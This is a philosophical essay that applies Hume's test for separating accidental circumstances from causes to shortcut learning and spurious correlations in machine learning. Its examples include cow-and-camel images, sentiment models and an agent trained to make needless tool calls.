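# Hume on accidental and causal regularities, applied to spurious correlations in machine learning

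## Shortcuts in machine learning and constant conjunction in Hume

Shortcut learning is a common failure of machine learning systems. A model, the program produced by training on examples, comes to depend on a feature that usually accompanied the right answer in those examples. It then makes mistakes when that feature is missing or accompanies a different answer. In the standard example, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that image recognition systems could identify cows on Alpine pastures yet miss them, or label them poorly, on a beach or among waves. The usual explanation is that these systems have learned, at least in part, to detect grass.

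In *Of knowledge and probability*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume raised a similar problem about people. He asked how anyone comes to believe that one thing causes another after observing only that one follows the other. He noticed that some circumstances around a cause are merely "conjoin'd by accident" with it, and he gave a test for finding them. If the effect occurs without a circumstance, that circumstance is not part of the cause. Which shortcuts does this test expose, which does it miss, and why? Any answer drawn from Hume is a reconstruction, because he wrote about the minds of people and animals.

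### How training rewards a shortcut

Suppose engineers want a program that labels photographs "cow" or "camel". The kind of animal is the target, the thing the model should predict. The engineers collect n photographs with correct labels and start from a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. For each photograph xᵢ with label yᵢ, a loss function ℓ gives a number that grows as the output f(xᵢ) departs from the label. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that should lower the average error:

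(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum includes only outputs and labels, not the part of the photograph that produced each output, so an answer based on the pasture lowers the average exactly as much as the same answer based on horns and hide. Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the procedure finds.

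*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents a thought experiment about a collection of images in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on these images can label most of the animals correctly from the landscape alone.

| | On grass | On sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 | 500 |

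Grass is a proxy here, a feature that accompanies the target in training but is not the target. The intended feature, the one the designers want the model to use, is the animal. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" correctly labels 950 of the 1,000 images, or 95%. It mislabels all 50 counterexamples, the 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass, where the proxy does not match the target. If the pairing reverses in use, with 475 cows on sand and 475 camels on grass, the same rule scores 5%. Its accuracy always equals the share of images that keep the old pairing, so the 95% reflects where the animals stood.

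A rule that read the animal's shape without mistakes would score 100% on this table. Training can still produce a model that relies on grass, partly because a large model can memorise the fifty exceptions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this as a particular weakness of models with more weights than the task needs, which may memorise the images that break the pattern one by one and never learn the relevant feature well. Such a model can reach zero error in training and still score only about 95% on new images from the same mix.

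Noise in reading shape can also make the background the better guide. Suppose the model reads shape correctly in 90% of images, whatever the background. Among the table's animals on sand, those the model reads as cows would include on average 22.5 real cows (90% of 25) and 47.5 camels (10% of 475), so "camel" is the better guess by about two to one. The rule with the lowest error therefore follows the sand and ignores the shape until the reading of shape is more than 95% reliable, and a model that learns this rule has found the best answer to the problem the engineers actually set.

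Networks sometimes prefer the less predictive of two features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, which is how well it indicates the target, from its availability, which covers whatever makes a model more likely to use the feature than the statistics alone would suggest. In its experiments, nonlinear models were more biased towards shortcuts than linear ones, and extra layers increased the bias. But predictivity still matters, since in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose.

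Ordinary testing does not reveal this problem, because engineers usually shuffle their examples and hold some back for the test. The test images then have the same mix as the training images, and the grass rule scores about 95% again. To expose the rule's weakness, engineers need a distribution shift, a difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts in terms of this contrast, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

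A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues shows that training data may not determine which rule a network should learn. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star at the top right or bottom left of the image and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images. The network could classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes appeared in other places. People would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training images marks shape as the right choice. Geirhos and colleagues accept that which solution counts as the intended one depends on the observer.

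Language models behave in the same way. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that kept only positive restaurant reviews that mention "ambiance" and negative ones that do not. The model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive review whenever the word appeared. Unlike the cow table, which has 50 counterexamples to its proxy, the 4,038 training examples had none. A proxy that always matches its target is very nearly the situation from which Hume starts.

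### Constant conjunction and the two definitions of cause

Hume uses "constant conjunction" to describe two kinds of thing that always occur together in our experience, such as flame and heat. We remember that heat accompanied every flame we observed, and "without any farther ceremony" we call the flame the cause and the heat the effect. Hume knew that many patterns are less regular. If nineteen of every twenty ships that go to sea have returned, he writes, he expects nineteen of the next twenty to return and one to perish. This is 95%, the same proportion as in the cow table. Hume treats such cases as probability, a weaker belief with the same origin.

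Near the end of his discussion (Treatise 1.3.14.31), Hume defines "cause" twice. The first definition describes a pattern among things: a cause comes just before another thing and next to it, and everything like the first stands in the same relation to something like the second. The second also requires the cause to come before the effect and next to it, but replaces the general pattern with a habit of mind. The two are so united that the idea of one leads us to form the idea of the other, and the sight of one gives us a livelier idea of the other, which for Hume is a belief.

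Hume's two definitions of cause do not cover the same cases. A regularity that nobody has noticed can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Someone who has only seen cows on grass may have the habit of expecting grass when they see a cow, even though the pattern fails at the coast a few miles away. *Hume Notes Causation*, a set of teaching notes, says that Hume never clarifies how the two definitions are related, which leaves his position extremely unclear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* reports that scholars also disagree about whether he thought causation consists wholly in constant conjunction.

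*Hume's Two Definitions* (2011) offers a reading of Hume that is especially helpful for the comparison with machines. It takes his definitions of cause to describe two procedures by which people reach causal judgements. One is association, in which a habit formed by past experience produces the judgement without deliberation. The other is comparison, in which a person deliberately reviews the cases. The paper illustrates comparison with a graduate student whose hands sometimes shook. Nerves and cold could not be the cause, because the hands had shaken without either, but every episode the student could recall had followed a lot of coffee. The student had not already formed a habit of expecting shaky hands after coffee. On this reading, the divergence between the definitions is not a problem, because the two procedures need not operate on the same occasions.

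Training resembles association much more than it resembles comparison. Clatterbuck (2023) defends the analogy in *Hume's Externalist Gambit*. For Hume, ideas become linked when the corresponding experiences occur together, and the strength of the link depends on how often they do. In a neural network, the links are weights, and experience changes them. Hume applied his theory to animals too. He says that a dog infers its master's anger from a tone of voice, and that changing the dog's experience changes its inferences.

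The analogy has limits. Clatterbuck grants that the statistical tools for adjusting weights are far more sophisticated than anything Hume envisaged. In Hume's account, the more often a feature accompanies an effect, the more strongly the mind associates the two. A network instead adjusts its weights to reduce error. Once it has eliminated most of the error by relying on grass, it has little reason to learn the animal's shape, however often shape and label occur together. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the most common loss function for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor. They compare this with an effect in animal learning, in which an animal that already associates a light with food sometimes fails to learn a new cue that predicts the food equally well. A Humean mind would probably learn to associate both grass and shape with the label,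 whereas a network may learn only one of them.

Hume's account is also hard to apply here because his causes come before their effects, whereas the grass and the cow appear in the photograph together and the task is to name the animal. The reconstruction therefore has to use his terms more loosely, so that a "circumstance" can be any feature of an example and the "effect" can be either the target or the model's output.

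### Where non-causal patterns come from

One thing can be constantly conjoined with another in a set of examples without causing it. Such a pattern can arise by chance. If ten photographs have 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss, any one feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about ten would be expected to match perfectly. With twenty photographs, the expected number falls to about 0.01.

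A correlation is much sturdier when it has a common cause, a third factor that produces both of the correlated things. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. One could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness, but changing the tides would not change the brightness. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* applies the same analysis to a standard test set of land birds and water birds, in which the bird's characteristics determine both its habitat and its label. Habitat and label are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other.

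The way people collect data can also create a pattern that doesn't exist outside the data. If the only photographer who signs the pictures happens to photograph water birds, the signature will predict "water bird" only in that collection. The cow table probably mixes the last two sources. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the pairing to selection in how people take pictures, while Geirhos and colleagues point out that grazing cows usually are surrounded by grassland. These explanations can both be true. The source of a pattern matters in practice because more photographs will remove a coincidence, but not a pattern that comes from how cattle live or from habits that every photographer shares. Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large data sets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

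Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text together, stays close to that usage and attributes spurious correlations to coincidence or to confounding by a common cause. Most machine learning research uses the word more loosely, often for any correlation that designers do not want a model to use. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang classified, only 12 explained spuriousness in causal terms. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* stresses that even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

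### Two questions about world and model

The same survey distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is present in the data, from a shortcut, which exists only when a trained model relies on such a correlation for its output. Looser usage tends to blur this distinction. A model trained on a data set full of cows on grass may therefore learn the shortcut or, with luck and good design, avoid it.

We can ask two questions about any feature, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. The first is whether the feature causes the target in the world or is part of what the target is. The second is whether the feature causes the model's output. The first question includes parts because a cow's anatomy is part of what a cow is, but does not cause it to be a cow in the way that flame causes heat. Grass is neither a cause nor a part, since a cow on a beach is still a cow.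 But if pasting the same cow onto a picture of sand changes the model's label to "camel", the background was causing the output. A shortcut is a feature that causes the model's output but neither causes the target nor is part of it. A metal token on a chest X-ray is another example, since it does not cause pneumonia but can change a model's prediction of it.

The labels for the 25 cows on sand are enough to show that an animal can be a cow without any grass around it. What the cows show about the model depends on how it classifies them. If it labels all 25 "camel" and changes its answer when someone replaces the sand with grass, then grass affects its output even though grass has no bearing on whether the animal is a cow.

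## How Hume separates accidental circumstances from causes

The step from "this cow is standing on sand" to "grass is no part of what makes an animal a cow" follows a test that Hume gave in a discussion of bad reasoning. In the section of the *Treatise* called "Of unphilosophical probability" (1.3.13), Hume describes four ways in which people come to believe things on grounds that philosophers reject. In three of them, evidence gains or loses force, for instance because a memory has faded or an argument has too many steps. The fourth is prejudice, which he traces to general rules that people form rashly. His examples are the stereotypes of his day that an Irishman cannot have wit and a Frenchman cannot have solidity. Someone with such a prejudice will keep to it even during an agreeable conversation with an Irishman. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary,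 considers this persistence despite an actual counterexample the interesting thing about prejudice.

### Habit, prejudice and the man in the cage

Hume thinks prejudice comes from the same habit that produces all our beliefs about causes (1.3.13.8). Habit works with full force when a new object is exactly like the ones we are used to, and with less force when it is only similar. A man used to eating pears and peaches will make do with melons, and a drunkard who prefers red wine will take white. If habit didn't extend to similar objects, we could hardly learn from experience, since no two flames are quite alike. But an object can resemble earlier ones in respects that have nothing to do with the effect.

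In the next paragraph, Hume explains how this goes wrong. Almost every cause comes with a "complication of circumstances", some essential to the effect and others present only by accident. When the accidental circumstances are numerous, striking and often found with the essential ones, they can lead us to expect the usual effect even when the essential ones are missing. For example, someone who has passed the same pasture hundreds of times, always with a cow in it, half expects a cow on seeing the pasture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* makes a similar distinction for neural networks, between a feature's predictivity and its availability. Predictivity corresponds roughly to how often a circumstance accompanies the cause, and availability to how striking the circumstance is.

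Hume's example is a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage. The man knows from experience that the iron is solid and that he will not fall, but he still trembles when he looks down. Depth has accompanied falling and harm so often that depth alone calls up the idea of them. Hume adds that the idea of falling excites fear, and the fear makes the idea livelier, which increases the fear further.

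Hume's example of the man in the cage is less tidy than he suggests. Height is not superfluous, because a dangerous fall requires both height and a lack of support. The man is high up but supported, so his imagination passes from part of the cause to the whole effect. Someone who expects a cow on seeing grass, by contrast, relies on something that was never part of the cause. Habit produces both mistakes in the same way, but different rules correct them.

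The trembling man also raises a difficulty for Hume's own theory. Hume holds that all reasoning about causes is an effect of custom, or habit, so he must explain how the man's judgement that he is safe can conflict with his imagination when both follow custom. He answers that custom produces two sorts of general rules, rash and corrective. People follow a rash rule when they notice a resemblance and immediately expect the usual effect. When they later compare such inferences with their more reliable reasoning, they find them irregular and form wider, corrective rules about which inferences to trust. Hume says that ordinary people commonly follow the rash rules, while wise people follow the corrective ones. He admits that a sceptic can enjoy this result, because following general rules is a very unphilosophical way to reason, yet it is also the only way to correct unphilosophical reasoning.

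### The test and the rules behind it

Hume writes at 1.3.13.11 that we learn from the corrective rules how to distinguish accidental circumstances from efficacious causes. When we find that an effect can occur without some circumstance, we infer that the circumstance is "not a part of the efficacious cause", even if the two have often occurred together. The graduate student with the shaking hands in *Hume's Two Definitions* reasoned this way when dismissing nerves and cold as causes.

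Unlike habit, Hume's test disregards frequency. When engineers train a model on the cow photographs, the 475 cows on grass contribute 475 of the 1,000 terms in the average error and the cows on sand only 25, so the pasture is still a good guide for most of the cows. Under Hume's test, a single clear case of a cow on sand outweighs all 475 cows on grass. Hume admits that the frequent conjunction still affects the imagination after judgement has dismissed it.

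Hume gives the corrective rules two sections later, in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects* (1.3.15). He begins from the claim that anything may produce anything, so we can learn what causes what only from experience. He then lists eight rules, which Mattey identifies with the reflective rules of 1.3.13. The first three repeat the conditions in Hume's first definition of cause, and four of the others support the test.

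- Rule 4: a given cause always has one and the same effect, and a given effect always comes from one and the same cause. Hume says that we learn this from experience, and that it allows us to generalise from one "clear experiment" without waiting for repetitions.
- Rule 5: when different objects produce the same effect, they do so by means of some quality that they share.
- Rule 6: when two similar objects have different effects, the difference must come from the respect in which the objects differ.
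- Rule 8: an object that exists for any time "in its full perfection" without the effect is not its sole cause, and needs some other principle to assist it.

Rule 7, about effects that increase and diminish with their causes, matters less here, but Hume adds a warning that applies to any pattern learned from a narrow range of cases. Reducing a pleasant heat reduces the pleasure, but increasing the heat does not necessarily increase the pleasure, because beyond a certain point it hurts.

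Hume thought such rules very easy to invent but extremely difficult to apply. Everything in nature comes with so many circumstances that an inquirer must separate the superfluous ones and "enquire by new experiments" whether each circumstance of the first experiment was essential. The inquirer must then examine the circumstances of the new experiments in the same way. Hume expected still more difficulty in the study of the mind, where the relevant circumstances often escape notice. The demand for new experiments goes further than the test at 1.3.13.11, which applies when we happen to find an effect without a particular circumstance, because it requires the inquirer to look for such cases.

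### The test on the cows and camels

If we treat grass as the circumstance and "this animal is a cow" as the effect in the collection of cows and camels, each of Hume's rules leads to a different comparison.

| Photographs | Rule | Conclusion about "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on sand | The test, with rule 4 | Grass is no part of the cause |
| Camels on grass | Rule 8 | Grass is not the sole cause |
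| Cows on grass and cows on sand | Rule 5 | The cause is something that both groups share |
| Cows on grass and camels on grass | Rule 6 | The cause is something in which the two groups differ |

Only the cows on sand remove grass altogether. The camels on grass show that grass is not enough to make an animal a cow, but many causes are not enough by themselves. Air, for example, does not start a fire without fuel and heat, but it is part of what makes a fire burn. The man in the cage has the same kind of evidence as someone looking at the camels, since being high up without falling shows only that height needs something else before it does harm.

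Suppose all 500 cows had stood on grass, along with 25 of the camels. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" would now label 975 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. By rule 8, the 25 camels on grass would show that grass alone does not make an animal a cow. But nothing in the collection would show that grass is irrelevant, so an inquirer with only these photographs and Hume's rules could conclude that a cow is an animal of a certain shape standing on grass.

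The test also assumes that the effect really occurred. If every cow in the collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, and a labeller then mistakenly swapped 5% of the labels in each group, the counts would be the same as before, but the 25 "cows" on sand would be camels. A single case can outweigh hundreds only if someone has checked it, which is why Hume's requirement of a clear experiment matters.

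Rules 5 and 6 require comparisons that a collection of ordinary photographs rarely provides. Photographs of cows on grass and camels on grass differ in the animal, but probably also in the country, the light and the camera. Rule 6 identifies the animal alone as the cause only if everything else is the same. Getting such a comparison usually takes a new experiment, such as photographing one cow in two places, or cutting it out of one picture and pasting it into another. Researchers now run similar experiments on trained models.

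A circumstance may also pass the test only because nobody has varied it. If all 500 cows wore ear tags and no camel did, the tags would pass every comparison in the table, just as the cows' anatomy does, and ruling them out would require a cow without a tag.

### Why the test depends on rule 4

The test checks whether a circumstance is necessary, and draws a conclusion about whether it is part of the cause. These are different questions. The argument that connects them runs as follows, with C for the circumstance and E for the effect:

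1. Suppose that C is part of the cause of E.
2. E never arises except from that cause (the second half of rule 4).
3. The cause is never complete without C, because C is part of it.
4. So E never occurs without C.
5. But here is a case of E without C, so C is not part of the cause.

The reasoning is valid, but step 2 is often false of causes as people ordinarily describe them. The student's hands had shaken on days without nerves, so the student concluded too quickly that nerves were not the cause. Nerves do make people's hands shake, and they may yet do so to this student on a day without coffee. When each of several causes can produce an effect alone, the test wrongly rules out all of them, because the effect sometimes occurs without each one. It would even rule out height as a cause of harm, since people also come to harm on level ground.

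Hume uses Rule 5 to deal with effects that seem to have several causes. If coffee and nerves both make hands shake, they must share some quality that is the real cause, perhaps that both raise the level of adrenaline. The test then gives the right answer, because the student's hands can shake without nerves and without coffee, but not without the adrenaline. This solution works whenever the alternatives share a quality that somebody can find, and Rule 4 assumes that they always share one.

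Millican (2024), in *Hume as Regularity Theorist—After All!*, takes Hume to derive all eight rules from the first definition of cause, but points out that the second half of rule 4 does not obviously follow from constant conjunction. "Every A is followed by a B" does not imply "every B follows an A". Hume does not claim that it does, since he says we learn rule 4 from experience. The test therefore rests on experience too, so someone who has often seen one effect arise from several causes has a reason to distrust it.

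The same problem affects the features that designers want a model to use. Suppose 300 of the 500 cow photographs show the head and the other 200 show only the hindquarters. A photograph can show a cow without its head, so the test rules out the head for the same reason as the grass. Under Rule 5, we then look for what the front and back views have in common, which is that both belong to one kind of animal. No single patch of the image corresponds to this shared feature. An inquirer who applies only the test, one visible feature at a time, may therefore discard good evidence along with the proxy.

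A more careful test removes one circumstance and leaves the others as they were. If the student skips coffee on an otherwise identical day and the shaking stops, coffee was part of the cause on days like that, even if nerves cause the shaking on other days. Under this test, a photograph of a cow on sand somewhere in the collection is no longer enough to decide the question, because it differs from the other photographs in many ways besides the sand. Even this test fails when two sufficient causes are present together. On a day with plenty of coffee and an examination, the student's hands might keep shaking if only one were removed, so the student would have to remove both to learn that either mattered.

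### An accident without exceptions

Every case so far has had an exception to find. Hume says that accidental circumstances are *frequently* conjoined with a cause, which allows for cases where one occurs without the other. It is much less clear what he could say about an accidental circumstance that is always conjoined with the cause.

Just after his two definitions of cause, at 1.3.14.32, Hume rejects the distinction that philosophers drew between a cause and an occasion, meaning an event that only gives something else the opportunity to act. He says that an occasion is "a real cause" if it involves constant conjunction, and otherwise is no relation at all and supports no argument. This rules out the possibility that two things always occur together and neither causes the other.

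Not every perfect pattern in a set of data raises this difficulty, because Hume's first definition covers *all* the objects that resemble the cause, including those nobody has photographed. Even if every photograph in a collection showed a cow on grass or a camel on sand, one cow on a beach elsewhere would keep grass from satisfying the definition. An observer who had seen only these photographs and called grass a cause would be mistaken about the world by Hume's definition.

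Hume cannot call a regularity accidental if it has no exceptions anywhere. Suppose that every cow that ever lives happens to stand on grass, and that nothing else ever does. If we set aside the requirement that a cause come first, grass then satisfies his definition of a cause. Beebee (2014), in *Hume and the Problem of Causation*, lists accidental regularities among the standard problems for simple regularity theories of causation, along with common causes. Lightning involves a common cause, because one electrical discharge produces both the flash and the thunder. The flash comes just before the thunder, and thunder does not occur without it, so no exception rules out the flash as the cause, even though the thunder comes from the sudden heating of the air and not from the light.

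Hume came closer to a solution, possibly without noticing, in his later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748; Standard Ebooks text). He defines a cause there as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then restates this "in other words" as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

The definition states that the first kind of object is always enough for the second, while the restatement makes the first necessary, so the two are not equivalent. Millican thinks that Hume seems to have reversed the link between the two objects, and suggests that Hume may have had rule 4 in mind. If so, the restatement means that objects of the second kind never occur without objects of the first. That would supply the premise that the test needs, but an accident without exceptions would satisfy the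 restatement too.

The sentence can also be about what would have happened to one particular object in different circumstances. This reading excludes the accident, because this cow would still have been a cow if someone had led it off the grass, even if nobody ever does. Later philosophers developed counterfactual theories of causation from this idea. But Hume does not explain how we could know such a thing when all our experience is of cows on grass, and he cannot appeal to constant conjunction, because it supports the opposite answer equally well. The *Enquiry* also offers little help with method. Mattey notes that it omits the discussion of rash general rules, and according to Millican it also omits the eight rules.

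### Three readings of Hume on causation

Whether Hume should have worried about such an accident depends on what he thought causation was, and his readers disagree about that.

Millican defends the traditional reading of Hume, on which causation is regularity in the world. He argues that scholars have concentrated on the paragraphs leading up to the two definitions, where Hume says that necessity exists in the mind, and have neglected the later passages where he applies the definitions. In those passages Hume uses the first definition, about constant conjunction, to decide what causes what. He argues, for example, that matter may well cause thought, because when we find things constantly conjoined, we should regard them as causes and effects "upon that account only".

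On this reading, a pattern with no exceptions anywhere is causal, and it makes no sense to say that it might still be an accident. This is less odd than it sounds, because few patterns as crude as "where there is grass there is a cow" would survive a determined search for exceptions, and Hume praises philosophers for searching where ordinary people attribute irregular events to chance. Millican also allows constant conjunctions to include mathematical relations between quantities, which are less likely to hold by coincidence. But the flash and the thunder remain a problem, because their conjunction is not a coincidence.

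A second group of scholars holds that Hume believed in real causal powers and denied only that we can know their nature. John Wright began this sceptical realist reading in 1983, and Edward Craig and Galen Strawson developed versions of it later in the decade. For Strawson, causation is whatever in the world makes things behave regularly. As Beebee explains Wright's version, when we call something a cause, we ascribe a hidden feature to it. If we could detect that feature, we could infer the effect from it without any experience.

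The sceptical realist can say that an accidental regularity without exceptions differs from a causal one because no power connects the two things that occur together. But we cannot detect the power, so observing more cases would never reveal the difference, and Hume's test would give the same result for both. On the realist reading, then, the word "accident" has a meaning in these cases, but no one can tell when it applies.

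The reading on which Hume believes in hidden causal powers also fits badly with *Treatise* 1.3.14.32, where a real cause requires only constant conjunction. Millican thinks that Hume's discussion of free will counts against this reading even more strongly. There Hume challenges anyone who believes that matter is subject to a stronger necessity than human action to show that we have an idea of that necessity. He says that no one can. The challenge would lose its force if we could refer to hidden powers without having an idea of them. Beebee acknowledges, however, that Hume often writes as though such powers exist, especially in the *Enquiry*, where he calls the powers that govern nature "wholly unknown to us".

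The third reading, projectivism, comes from Simon Blackburn (1990), and Beebee has defended a version of it. On this reading, when we call one thing the cause of another, we express our readiness to infer the second from the first and speak as though the connection were out in the world, rather than describing a further connection between them. Such claims can still be correct or incorrect. Beebee draws a comparison with Hume's view of beauty. Hume locates beauty in the mind of the beholder but insists that good critics, applying the rules of art, set a true standard of taste. For causes, the rules of 1.3.15 would set the standard.

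If the link between grass and cows were an exceptionless accident, an observer who knew every case and applied Hume's eight rules would find no fault with the inference from grass to cow. A projectivist using those rules must therefore call grass a cause, just as the regularity theorist does. But projectivism allows people to improve their standard of judgement. They could add a rule that an inference must also hold up under deliberate changes, including changes that nobody has yet made, and then refuse to call the pattern causal.

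The textual case for projectivism is weak. Beebee concedes that Hume's writing contains virtually no direct evidence for it, and that a philosopher of his time could hardly have formulated such a view. Millican, who favoured projectivism in 2007, now rejects it, partly because Hume assigns causal reasoning to the faculty that discovers objects "as they really stand in nature" and contrasts that faculty with taste.

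The regularity reading has the strongest case on this point, because Hume comes nearest to the question in 1.3.14.32 and answers it plainly. Beebee suspects that Hume was not especially interested in many of the issues that divide his readers. His main concern was to show that we can discover causes only through experience, a point common to all three readings.

They also agree about the patterns that matter most in training a model, which hold without exception in the training data but not outside it. In the restaurant reviews described earlier, the word "ambiance" appeared in every positive review and no negative one, but only because the experimenters had removed every review that broke the pattern. No reading of Hume makes the word a cause of the diners' satisfaction. A single positive review without the word would have been enough to rule it out by his test, but the filter had removed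 all such reviews.

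## The case for Hume's test: varying one circumstance at a time

Anyone can take a positive review that praises the "ambiance", replace that word with "atmosphere" and give both versions to a sentiment model. If the prediction changes, the new word caused the change, because the rest of the review stayed the same.

This procedure can show that a circumstance made the difference, because Hume's sixth rule allows that conclusion when everything else is the same. The test he states at 1.3.13.11 can only rule a circumstance out. A defender of Hume can argue that nothing more is needed. On this view, shortcuts go unnoticed because the examples are too few or too alike, and the remedy is wider experience, arranged so that one circumstance changes at a time. Researchers can do this without first deciding what a law of nature is or drawing a diagram of causes.

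The horse Clever Hans, an early example, seemed to understand human language and answer questions. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts, a careful examination found that he relied on the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. Language models have similar weaknesses. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, cite earlier findings that models change their answers when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question and abandon correct answers when a user pushes back, even though neither change affects which answer is right.

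Varying one circumstance at a time is easier with models than with horses or people. In the introduction to the *Treatise*, Hume complained that he could not experiment on his own mind as he could on physical objects, because thinking about the experiment would disturb what he wanted to observe. Engineers can give a model two versions of a question, with the same weights and no memory of one version when it answers the other, and repeat this thousands of times.

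Researchers may not have found most known shortcuts this way. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts detection methods into four families, and only one works by changing the input. The others look for examples that a model learns unusually easily, examine which parts of an input influenced the output, or analyse causal relations in the data. But these methods often only point engineers to a possible shortcut. If a map of the influential parts of a cow photograph highlights the grass, engineers have good reason to change the grass and check whether the output changes.

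### More data from the same source

Wider experience does not help if the same circumstances still occur together. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a language model to tell fake news from real news on a collection of Urdu articles. The model correctly classified 92.9% of held-out articles from that collection. On a second collection, in which half the articles were fake, it labelled 99.7% of them fake, and its accuracy was 50.1%.

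Haroon blames the length of the articles. In the first collection, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In the second, both kinds average about 160 to 170 words, so a model that had learned "long means fake" would label nearly everything fake. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in subject. Politics dominates the first, while the second includes many articles about cricket and entertainment.

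Haroon also cut every article in the first collection to at most 50 words and retrained the model. Accuracy on held-out articles from that collection fell only slightly, to 92.2%. The model could still be relying on length, since a typical real article, at 35 words, is shorter than a fake one cut to 50. To test length alone, one would lengthen a real article without changing what it reports and check whether the model's label changes.

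### Cues that trigger unneeded searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment of this kind on an agent, a language model that can use tools while it answers a question. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is small and old by current standards, and it could search the web or run Python programs. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A correct final answer received a reward of 1 and any other answer 0, so a useless search carried no penalty.

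The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from Python. In each training run, Yang and colleagues attached one cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. The cues did not affect which tool a question needed. Three cues suggested searching: a line that looked like a web index entry, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The other three suggested programming: the header of a programming notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and a "code" tag.

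After training, the agent received each test question both with and without the cue. The table shows how often agents trained with a search cue on the factual questions searched the web when given mathematics problems, where searching is no use. The harder problems came from the same collection as the training questions, and the school problems from a different one.

| Cue in training | Harder problems, no cue | Harder problems, cue | School problems, no cue | School problems, cue |
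|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index line | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Answer tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The largest rise in searching was 39.2 points. The same cues raised searching by at most 0.4 points in the model before this training, and by at most 1.8 points in a model trained on the same questions without cues. The agent must therefore have learned the habit from how cues were paired with questions.

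The agent trained with the web index line searched over forty times as often when the line was present, but it solved about the same share of the school problems, 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it. Someone checking only the final answers could easily have missed the difference in searching. The answer tags lowered accuracy on the school problems more, from 93.4% without them to 81.6% with them.

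Yang and colleagues then subtracted half a point from the agent's reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. This penalty reduced the effect of the search cues to at most 0.3 points without lowering accuracy. It may have worked by supplying counterexamples. Some factual questions need no search, so the agent would now have seen the cue on questions where searching lowered its reward. But an agent that had simply learned to search less would produce the same figures on mathematics. Yang and colleagues tried the penalty only with search cues.

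### Equal conjunctions and unequal habits

These results fit Hume's psychology poorly. In *Of the probability of causes*, Hume says that habit arises from the frequent conjunction of objects and "must acquire new force from each instance". On this account, 500 mathematics questions with a code cue should have produced as strong a habit as 500 factual questions with a search cue, but they did not. On factual questions from the training collection, the notebook header lowered the rate of Python calls by 0.3 points and the "code" tag raised it by 0.7. The script line raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it also raised it by 4.1 points in a model trained without cues.

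Yang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to skill. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. It had learned to search well but had made little progress with Python, so it had no successful habit of using Python that it could associate with the code cue. A follower of Hume could accept this explanation. Both kinds of cue always accompanied their questions, but the conjunction that mattered was the sequence of cue, tool call and reward, which was probably less regular in mathematics.

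This reply does not explain the result when Yang and colleagues swapped the cues. They attached the code cues to the factual questions, where the agent did learn to search, and unneeded searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The questions, the tool and the number of pairings were the same as in the runs with search cues, so by Hume's sixth rule the difference in results must come from the cues.

Hume allows for such a difference elsewhere in the *Treatise* (1.3.9), where he says that resemblance strengthens an inference from cause to effect and that a great lack of resemblance can almost destroy it. In his example, we can infer the ocean's extent with equal certainty by seeing it from a high promontory or by hearing the waves, but seeing it gives us a livelier idea because the image resembles the ocean and the sound does not. Similarly, a "reference" tag is closer in meaning to a web search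 than a notebook header is.

Habits from earlier training would explain the result just as well. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of text in which notebook headers accompany programs and references accompany sources, and the five hundred new pairings had to compete with those associations. The result for the answer tags slightly favours this explanation. An instruction about formatting does not resemble a search, but it is common in systems that look up documents before answering, and it produced the largest rise on the harder problems. Testing an invented word, which has no meaning or earlier associations, would help separate the two explanations.

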